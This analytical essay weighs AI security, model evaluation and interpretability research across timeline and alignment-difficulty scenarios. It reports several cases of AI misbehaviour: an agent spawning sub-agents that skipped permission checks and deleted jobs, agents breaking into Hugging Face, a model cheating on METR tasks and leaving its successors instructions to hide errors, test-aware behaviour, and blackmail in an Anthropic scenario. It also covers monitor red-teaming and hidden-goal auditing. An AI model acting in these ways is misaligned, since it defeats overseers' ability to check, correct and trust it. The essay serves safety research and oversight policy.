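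If timelines are long and alignment is hard, countries may need to agree to slow down. Inspectors could check that the known data centres had stopped training larger models, but a stolen copy could be running or being trained further at an undeclared site. A government that suspected this would have a reason to leave the agreement. Stolen methods might be even more damaging, because if algorithms improved at the historical rate for another five years, a forbidden training run would need only about 1/180 of the computing power and would be far easier to hide. Security limits how many parties could cheat, though it can't prove that everyone is complying.

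Information security helps appreciably in all four scenarios, but in two of them the benefit depends on how people use the extra time it gives them.

### When the danger is already inside

Information security helps much less when the threat is the developer's own AI. Unlike an outside attacker, an AI that writes a company's code already has passwords, computing power and people who rely on it. Limiting outgoing data makes it harder for such an AI to copy itself elsewhere, and requiring two people to approve access to the weights may keep the AI from reaching them. But a misaligned AI could also do harm without escaping, by quietly sabotaging safety research or influencing the training of its successor.

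Anthropic's August report describes an accident that shows how little a company may know about its own agents. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company's automated monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

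Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the accident. It also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These searches should work best against systems that are careless or only moderately good at hiding. In the hardest scenarios, the AI that reads the records may be misaligned too, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that models could collude.

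### Won't companies buy security anyway?

A company that spends billions on a model already has a strong reason to guard it, so a donor who pays for security may only be saving the company money. Karnofsky replies that AI companies struggle to hire good security staff because demand far exceeds supply. He also thinks the security industry has no ready-made solution. The weights are software, which is much harder to guard than uranium, and a state might go to extremes to get them. He finds it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in alignment. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* adds that few people combine security and AI skills, even at the leading companies.

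This is a better argument for working in security than for donating to it. The companies are richer now than when Karnofsky wrote and can outbid almost anyone for staff. But a theft could harm the world far more than it harms the company, so companies will probably spend too little on measures that mostly benefit everyone else, especially those that slow down their research.

Anthropic's experience supports this. The company's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a small prototype of a research network under extreme security. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could speed up a broad upgrade of its ordinary security. That may well have been the right decision, since the upgrade would help sooner, but it suggests that outside money makes more difference in long-term projects. The SL5 Task Force, for example, is developing prototypes for the highest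 security level and a standard that any company could adopt.

### Can anyone stop a determined state?

Pessimists point to the theft of plans for the F-35 fighter. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of them by breaking into less secure suppliers and moving on from there. The programme's intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, and the American government badly wanted to protect it. AI companies also depend on many suppliers, and they have to keep their models available to customers over the internet.

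Karnofsky replies that even imperfect security may make a theft take months, which could matter a great deal near the arrival of transformative AI. He adds that governments can threaten to retaliate if good security makes it likely that the victim will identify the thief, and that a thief may struggle to get full value from a model's weights without the surrounding software and its developers' know-how.

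Delaying the theft of model weights is a more realistic aim than preventing it. Suppose a spy agency tries to steal the weights once every two months, with a 50% chance of success each time. On average, it needs four months. If better security halves the chance of success, the average rises to eight months. The agency still gets the weights eventually, but a developer that needed six months of safety work is more likely to have finished it by then.

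Small security improvements may achieve less against a state agency that can try many routes at once. An agency with ten independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 99.9% of the time, and blocking one route reduces this only to 99.8%. If a criminal gang has just two such routes, blocking one reduces its chance from 75% to 50%. Modest security work therefore helps mainly against weaker attackers, while stopping a state takes a large programme that closes nearly every route.

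### Which measures would be ready in time?

| Measure | Approximate time needed |
|---|---|
| Building a small prototype of an isolated network and listing the controls it needs | Six months (Anthropic, April to September 2026) |
| Reducing access to the weights, keeping them in a few monitored systems and watching for insider threats | One year (RAND) |
| Moving research onto isolated networks | Probably more than one or two years (Anthropic, in May 2026) |
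| Protecting internet-connected models from the most capable states | Perhaps five years (RAND, in 2024) |

Only the measures in the first two rows could be ready for transformative AI in 2027, and a prototype alone doesn't protect anything. Even if companies had started on the measures in the last row when RAND published its estimate, they would have finished in about 2029. Anthropic has made some progress since May. It has run test workloads under extreme security to measure how much productivity is lost, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it has given physical security less attention.

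Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but it doesn't aim to finish its broad security upgrade until 1 July 2027.

New buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the highest levels of protection to start planning these now. A plan costs little compared with a secure data centre, so a company loses little if AI arrives before construction begins, and may save years if AI arrives in 2035.

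### Secrecy can hide the wrong things

Measures that keep out spies can also keep out auditors, regulators and independent researchers. Anthropic withholds the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are. The problem is worst for unreleased models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in August that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5. Few people outside the company could have examined the new model.

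Strong security also gives a company's leaders sole control of the model, which would help them if they wanted to use an obedient AI to seize power. Mia Taylor's estimate of the risk of a coup is highly speculative, but it suggests that this harm could be serious in the short, easy scenario. Karnofsky, too, worries that the most powerful systems could end up in the wrong hands. Some technical measures may reduce the danger. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could expose an employee who had secretly swapped in an altered model, but it wouldn't stop leaders who could approve the altered weights themselves.

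The drawbacks of secrecy depend on what the company is protecting. RAND's researchers note that most uses of a model don't require free access to its weights. An auditor can query a model through an interface that prevents copying, so a company can secure the weights and still allow outside scrutiny. Protecting training methods at the highest levels may mean dividing researchers into separate groups and restricting their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hamper productivity more than protecting weights does. Such rules would also make it harder for employees to notice wrongdoing in another team and for safety researchers to learn from one another.

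The case that protecting weights pays off in every scenario is therefore much stronger than the case that blanket secrecy about research does. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on the funding, access and independence of outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Tighter security need not reduce scrutiny if these evaluators can report what they find without a company's permission, but if the company can redact their conclusions, the public will still have to rely on the company's own account.

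## Does evaluation capacity pay off in every scenario?

Evaluation capacity includes tests, skilled staff, access, and the authority to publish results or make somebody act on them. Without that authority, the rest may achieve little. METR's team at Anthropic had only part of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them, because the company could redact any non-public information.

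Companies and a few outside groups test the companies' models. Governments have also set up testing bodies, including AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named the British and American institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI.

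Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. To test ability, evaluators might tell a model to break into a protected network and see whether it succeeds. To test tendency, they might give it an ordinary task and see whether it breaks rules to finish. AISI's hacking challenge in July mainly measured ability, but the ten runs in which models attacked real targets without being instructed to were evidence of tendency.

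Tests of what a model can do can support a simpler argument for safety than tests of how it tends to behave. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether it would agree to. Once it can, safety depends on safeguards and on the model's tendencies, which are both harder to establish. For example, in a 2024 study listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, several leading models schemed against their overseers when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This showed that the models could scheme, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

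### Which decisions could depend on a test?

A test, like the study in the worked example, is useful only if its result could change a decision. A company that would release a model regardless of the results gains nothing by testing it.

| Scenario | What evaluators could find out | What could depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Short, easy | Whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network | Who gets access, and with what safeguards |
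| Short, hard | Whether AIs can take over AI research, and whether they would sabotage it | Whether a company hands its research over to them |
| Long, easy | Which dangers are growing and which fears were mistaken | Which rules governments tighten or drop |
| Long, hard | Whether alignment methods keep failing as models improve | Whether countries agree to slow down |

Evaluation could be useful in all four scenarios. On a short timeline, a few companies make most of the important decisions, because governments have little time to respond. On a long one, governments can decide in advance which results they would act on. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late 2020s.

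### Have results changed decisions?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It did so partly because, in internal tests of the model's tendencies, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI was under pressure from a scandal as well as from the tests. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after that another incident would have been much more damaging. A company that shelves a public release also still has the model. If alignment is hard, a company that uses a misaligned AI for its own research may be in more danger from it than its customers would have been.

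A finding about Anthropic has had less effect on the company so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

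If a safeguard depends on whether a number has reached two, and reasonable estimates run from 1.3 to 3, a developer can nearly always defend the answer it prefers. A policy could avoid this by requiring the safeguard as soon as the range of estimates includes the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised new safety and security measures and an analysis of where the company stands against its own safety policy, but he did not announce a pause. The assessment had a larger immediate effect outside Anthropic, where it led Lifland and colleagues to move much of their forecast into 2027.

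Companies are more likely to act on findings when the problems are easy to fix. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can fix such weaknesses without giving up a product. Tests like this probably improve safety more often than findings that a model is too dangerous to release, though each improvement is smaller.

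### How METR measures ability

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the time people need, h is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

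P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

For example, if β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. It also compares the model with people who are new to a project, who usually take longer than someone already familiar with the work. Results vary widely between fields. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

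These errors matter less for a long-run trend than for a decision about one model. If horizons grow a hundredfold, a 30% error hardly affects the trend. But if a rule applied to every model with a horizon above ten hours, the same error could easily make it include the wrong models.

### How quickly tests expire

To locate the horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A little over three months later, it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

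Adding longer tasks would help only briefly. In METR's January figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a collection with tasks twice as long would stay useful for about three more months. If METR paid three experts to attempt each of 20 new 32-hour tasks, the attempts would take 1,920 hours, or about one person's working year, before any model had tried the tasks.

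In June METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model used its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a hidden test set, and in another it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored the cheating attempts.

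| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside test was inconclusive, so the evaluators had to trust the company's figures.

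According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Test questions also end up in training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations, ideally outside the AI companies, keep writing new tests and hold some of them back.

Any set of questions a funder pays for will therefore lose value over time. Staff who can write the next set, agreements that let them examine the next model, and methods that don't rely on fixed questions stay useful for longer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information so that it could assess how each company used AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small deployments without permission but could not make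 them hard to shut down. It plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026, when its conclusion may well be different.

Durable capacity is still scarce. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a single time-horizon evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. As of early September, METR had published none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. On a short timeline, a company may be using its next model before outsiders have finished evaluating the last one. New evaluators also need training, so a funder who waits for an emergency will be too late. On a long timeline, the same organisation can replace its tests many times, provided donors or governments keep funding it when public interest fades.

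### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than in ordinary use. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested, and this knowledge made covert actions less common, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement would disappear outside the tests.

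Those figures describe older models, but the problem persists. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI also found that during training the model had begun leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

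METR nevertheless found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. METR also said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learnt to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean that training had worked, or that the tests no longer detected misbehaviour.

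Evaluation awareness does little damage if alignment is easy, because a model that does what its developers intend has no bad behaviour to hide. If alignment is hard, a misaligned model may have a reason to behave well until its developers trust it. In the worked example, the test detected the short, hard scenario 80% of the time and was worth 1.4 points per unit of effort. If it detected the scenario only 40% of the time because models recognised the test, its value would fall to 0.36 points. At a 10% detection rate, a funder who still followed the results could expect 2.78 points, compared with 3.2 for taking the bet without a test.

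Tests of ability are less vulnerable. A model that completes a dangerous task is clearly able to do it, though one that fails may have done badly on purpose. In the short, hard scenario, evaluators can therefore be more confident in evidence that a model is dangerous than in evidence that it is safe.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying what models do in real work, where there is no test to recognise. They can also compare versions of a model from different stages of training, read its reasoning or look inside it for signs of deception. These methods need much more access than outsiders usually get before a release. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't show whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring.

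### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since begun embedding evaluators, on rather different terms.

Anthropic started with METR, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives many of the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in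 public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much less freedom and needs approval to publish its review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The eleven-week study of faster research was a separate project that began before the pledge.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them,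 or their successors, under control.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

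Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The restrictions matter because employees can point out problems that evaluators didn't know to look for.

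The pilots may also be too slow for the shortest forecasts. If Apollo's team started in December 2026, it would finish around April 2027, two months after the earliest date Lifland and colleagues extrapolated for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In that case, evaluators would be more useful if they could warn the company during the pilot, before their final report.

### Could evaluation make things worse?

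When respected outsiders evaluate a model, the public may come to believe that somebody independent is in control. METR tried to prevent this impression after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It explained that OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions based on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR added that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. Such disclosures make false reassurance less likely, but a politician or investor may remember only that METR examined the model.

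Evaluation can also help developers make models more capable. A good test of research ability gives a company something to train towards, and evaluators who find ways to get better performance from a model may teach its developers those methods. McCandlish gave a related reason for Anthropic's redactions, arguing that details of what was speeding up the company's research would show competitors how to speed up their own. If he is right, the evidence that would best convince outsiders may also be the most dangerous to publish.

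The harm from an ordinary test is probably small, because leading companies already have many tests of their own. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could do much more harm. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety. Companies could show such evidence to a government body like AISI or CAISI without publishing it, so that someone else could at least judge whether the secrecy was justified.

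The more serious weakness is that companies decide who evaluates them and what the evaluators see. METR accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

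METR depends on AI companies for access, but it has still criticized one of them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR wrote that the company's risk report "overall understates" how much its progress had accelerated. However, Anthropic had invited the study, and a company that feared the findings could have chosen not to invite one.

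Spies can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Outside evaluators therefore need better security as they gain more access.

Voluntary access is most likely to fail when a test result would force a company to give up its lead. Audit laws could make access compulsory, but inspectors would still need to know which records to request and how a model might produce misleading test results. A government that passed such a law in an emergency would have to rely on the few people who can already do this work.

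## Does interpretability help whether alignment is easy or hard?

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour alone can't show whether it is safe. Interpretability offers a second kind of evidence, from the calculations inside the model. Its supporters hope a deceptive AI would find it harder to disguise its internal processing than its answers. Sceptics think simpler methods usually work as well or better.

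### What researchers read inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode the token and what the model has computed from the text so far. Researchers who have the weights can record the activations, but the numbers aren't labeled. Models also seem to store more concepts than the list has numbers, so one number rarely stands for one concept.

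The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and find a set of weights that separates the two groups. If h is a list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

score = w · h + b

A high score from a probe suggests that a new answer is dishonest. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. But probes detect only what researchers thought to look for.

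Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn, without labelled examples, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People or AIs then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to discussions of AI regulation. Many features are hard to interpret, and some labels are wrong.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer tool that Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic. For each layer, they measure how a tiny change in the activations would change the model's final layer, both at that token and later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 text samples to get a matrix J. For any new activations h, the lens then calculates

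scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own step for turning its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The top-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. For instance, when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the top-scoring words include "ERROR".

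A convincing finding also needs an experiment that changes the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one in which Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replace the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answers 6 instead of 8.

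Interpretability tools are more likely than discoveries about a single model to stay useful as models change. Researchers can apply the J-lens to another model using the same method, but the "spider" pattern was found in one model, and that model's successor may store the concept differently. Some tools still need a lot of work for each new model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, has to learn a new dictionary.

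### Anthropic's plan for three degrees of difficulty

Planning safety research by alignment difficulty goes back at least to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

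Anthropic wanted a portfolio of research that would help most in the intermediate scenario and still be of some use in the optimistic and pessimistic ones. It called interpretability a "big, risky bet", and thought it might be the best hope in the harder part of the intermediate range. Interpretability could also help show which scenario was true. A model that passes very hard behavioural tests might be aligned or might be deceiving its testers, so the most optimistic and most pessimistic worlds could look the same. Anthropic thought telling them apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability, but "merely very difficult" with it.

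Anthropic's more recent work covers roughly the same range.

| Scenario | Plan in 2023 | Related work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Improve existing training methods and study misuse | New training methods for honesty, reports on criminal and state misuse |
| Intermediate | Find safer training methods and detect hidden misbehaviour | The bumpers proposal, AI agents that audit models, the J-lens |
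| Pessimistic | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and raise the alarm | Risk reports, independent evaluators inside the company |

A list of projects doesn't show how Anthropic divides its staff and money among them. But the company's expectations for interpretability seem to have changed since 2023, when it hoped eventually to review a model the way a programmer reviews code, and perhaps to provide strong guarantees of safety. The J-lens gives auditors clues, which they have to check in other ways.

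### If alignment is easy

A well-aligned model has no hidden aims to discover, so interpretability can mainly confirm that it is safe and help explain its ordinary faults.

As with the tests in the bumpers proposal, a clean result adds little when there was already little doubt that the model was aligned. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a tool flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. If only 1% of models are misaligned, more than nine in ten warnings are false. If half are misaligned, about nine in ten warnings are correct.

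Existing tools don't seem to help much with ordinary faults either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used AI agents to find thousands of odd behaviours in open models and work out their causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of random numbers a short function produced. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts.

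Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools would help another AI predict the effects of such edits. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It sometimes also had a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in plain English. None of the three tools made its predictions more accurate, and the same was true of predictors from OpenAI and Google.

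The tools nearly always detected both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they almost never revealed that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. One of the two plain-English tools stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The test put interpretability at a disadvantage in one respect, because the predictor could read activations but not alter them. Altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The study also looked at behaviours that the models had no particular reason to hide. Still, a full investigation by editing prompts costs only $1 to $2, so developers trying to explain an ordinary fault should probably start with that.

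Interpretability might help more against misuse, the main danger if alignment is easy. Amodei suggests that developers who could look inside a model might find out what dangerous knowledge it has and systematically block the tricks people use to extract it. Developers now find most of these tricks by trial and error.

### If a model has something to hide

At intermediate levels of difficulty, a model may misbehave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a case in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

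The researchers then removed the patterns for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from 0.

This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But it still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Nanda raises another doubt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of outside reviews that Anthropic invited. Removing the patterns may simply have made the model less likely to write words such as "test", which would matter because what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

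The J-lens also revealed goals that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model tried to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and hid this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens even when the model answered unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the hidden goal. Nanda was impressed because human auditors had taken a long time to discover this goal. He also warned that such training tends to make a model think about its hidden goal all the time, so a goal that arose naturally might be harder to find.

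In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability with simpler methods more directly. They trained 56 versions of an open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

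The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time with the best tool. In that tool, a second AI wrote many varied document openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than as a chat. The continuations often revealed things that the model hid in conversation.

The interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession, partly because noisy results distracted the agent from better lines of investigation. One tool meant to make models more honest was harmful overall because it led them to admit faults they didn't have.

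Interpretability sometimes made a big difference in individual cases. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent detected one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 without it. But the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two simpler tools.

AuditBench didn't include the J-lens, and its investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that often used its tools badly. A more capable agent might get more out of them. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in activations, which may make the hidden behaviours easier to find than natural ones. The results justify giving auditors interpretability tools in addition to simpler methods, but not as a replacement for them.

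Interpretability may also help developers correct the problems they find. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model became more honest even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the J-lens. When the researchers removed the patterns corresponding to those words, most of the improvement disappeared.

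### If alignment is hard

Supporters of interpretability once argued that it would be indispensable against a capable, deceptive AI, which could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear. Nanda used to agree, but in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) he argues that interpretability also falls short of the standard these supporters applied to behavioural tests.

Nanda's main objection is that interpretability can't prove a model is honest. Researchers might find signs of deception, but if they find none, they may have missed something. It is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% or 99.99% of the model to rule out deception. Their tools introduce errors, and a very capable model might also learn to disguise its activations. Nanda doesn't expect human researchers to reach high reliability (something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) against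 superintelligence by any method.

One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied.

A stronger reply is that researchers may have overestimated how well simple questioning works. Developers put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so the commercial model's answers could be less trustworthy than its activations. Nanda agreed in principle, but thought that some behavioural methods could still work on such models.

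One reader argued in a LessWrong reply that it might be enough to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next, without finding every trace of it. This assumes that a mostly aligned AI would help make its successor better aligned. The trend is much easier to measure, but this approach fails if models are getting better at hiding deception as fast as they are becoming more deceptive.

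Unreliable tools can still be useful together. If behavioural tests miss 20% of misaligned models and an interpretability tool misses 60%, the two together miss 12%, provided their failures are independent. The interpretability tool adds nothing if it also misses every model that the tests miss. Nanda values interpretability mainly because its errors may differ from those of other methods, and he thinks it could help with systems that are dangerous but not yet superhuman.

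In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how this view led his team to give up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results that connect to a concrete safety goal. His example is Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where simply adjusting activations worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin, the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda considers its most ambitious vision probably dead.

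Where alignment is hardest, interpretability might still provide a warning. If the J-lens showed many words such as "secretly" and "fraud", developers would have a reason to stop, even if they didn't know how to build a safer model. But the lens picks up less than a tenth of the model's total activity, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the part it reads.

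A warning also has to persuade people. One reader of Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that an AI was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. A company's rivals could fairly easily dismiss a list of words from an experimental tool. The tool would probably be more persuasive if it led investigators to a sabotaged program that everyone could examine.

### When written reasoning reveals less

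Until now, overseers have often been able to read a model's reasoning without interpretability, because leading models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer. Another AI can search that text for signs of bad intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Nanda's commentary explains why this might happen as models improve. A model can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces the next token. For a hard problem, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so its important reasoning tends to end up in the text. A more capable model can do more steps internally, so it needs to write down fewer of them. Nanda doesn't expect this kind of monitoring to work forever.

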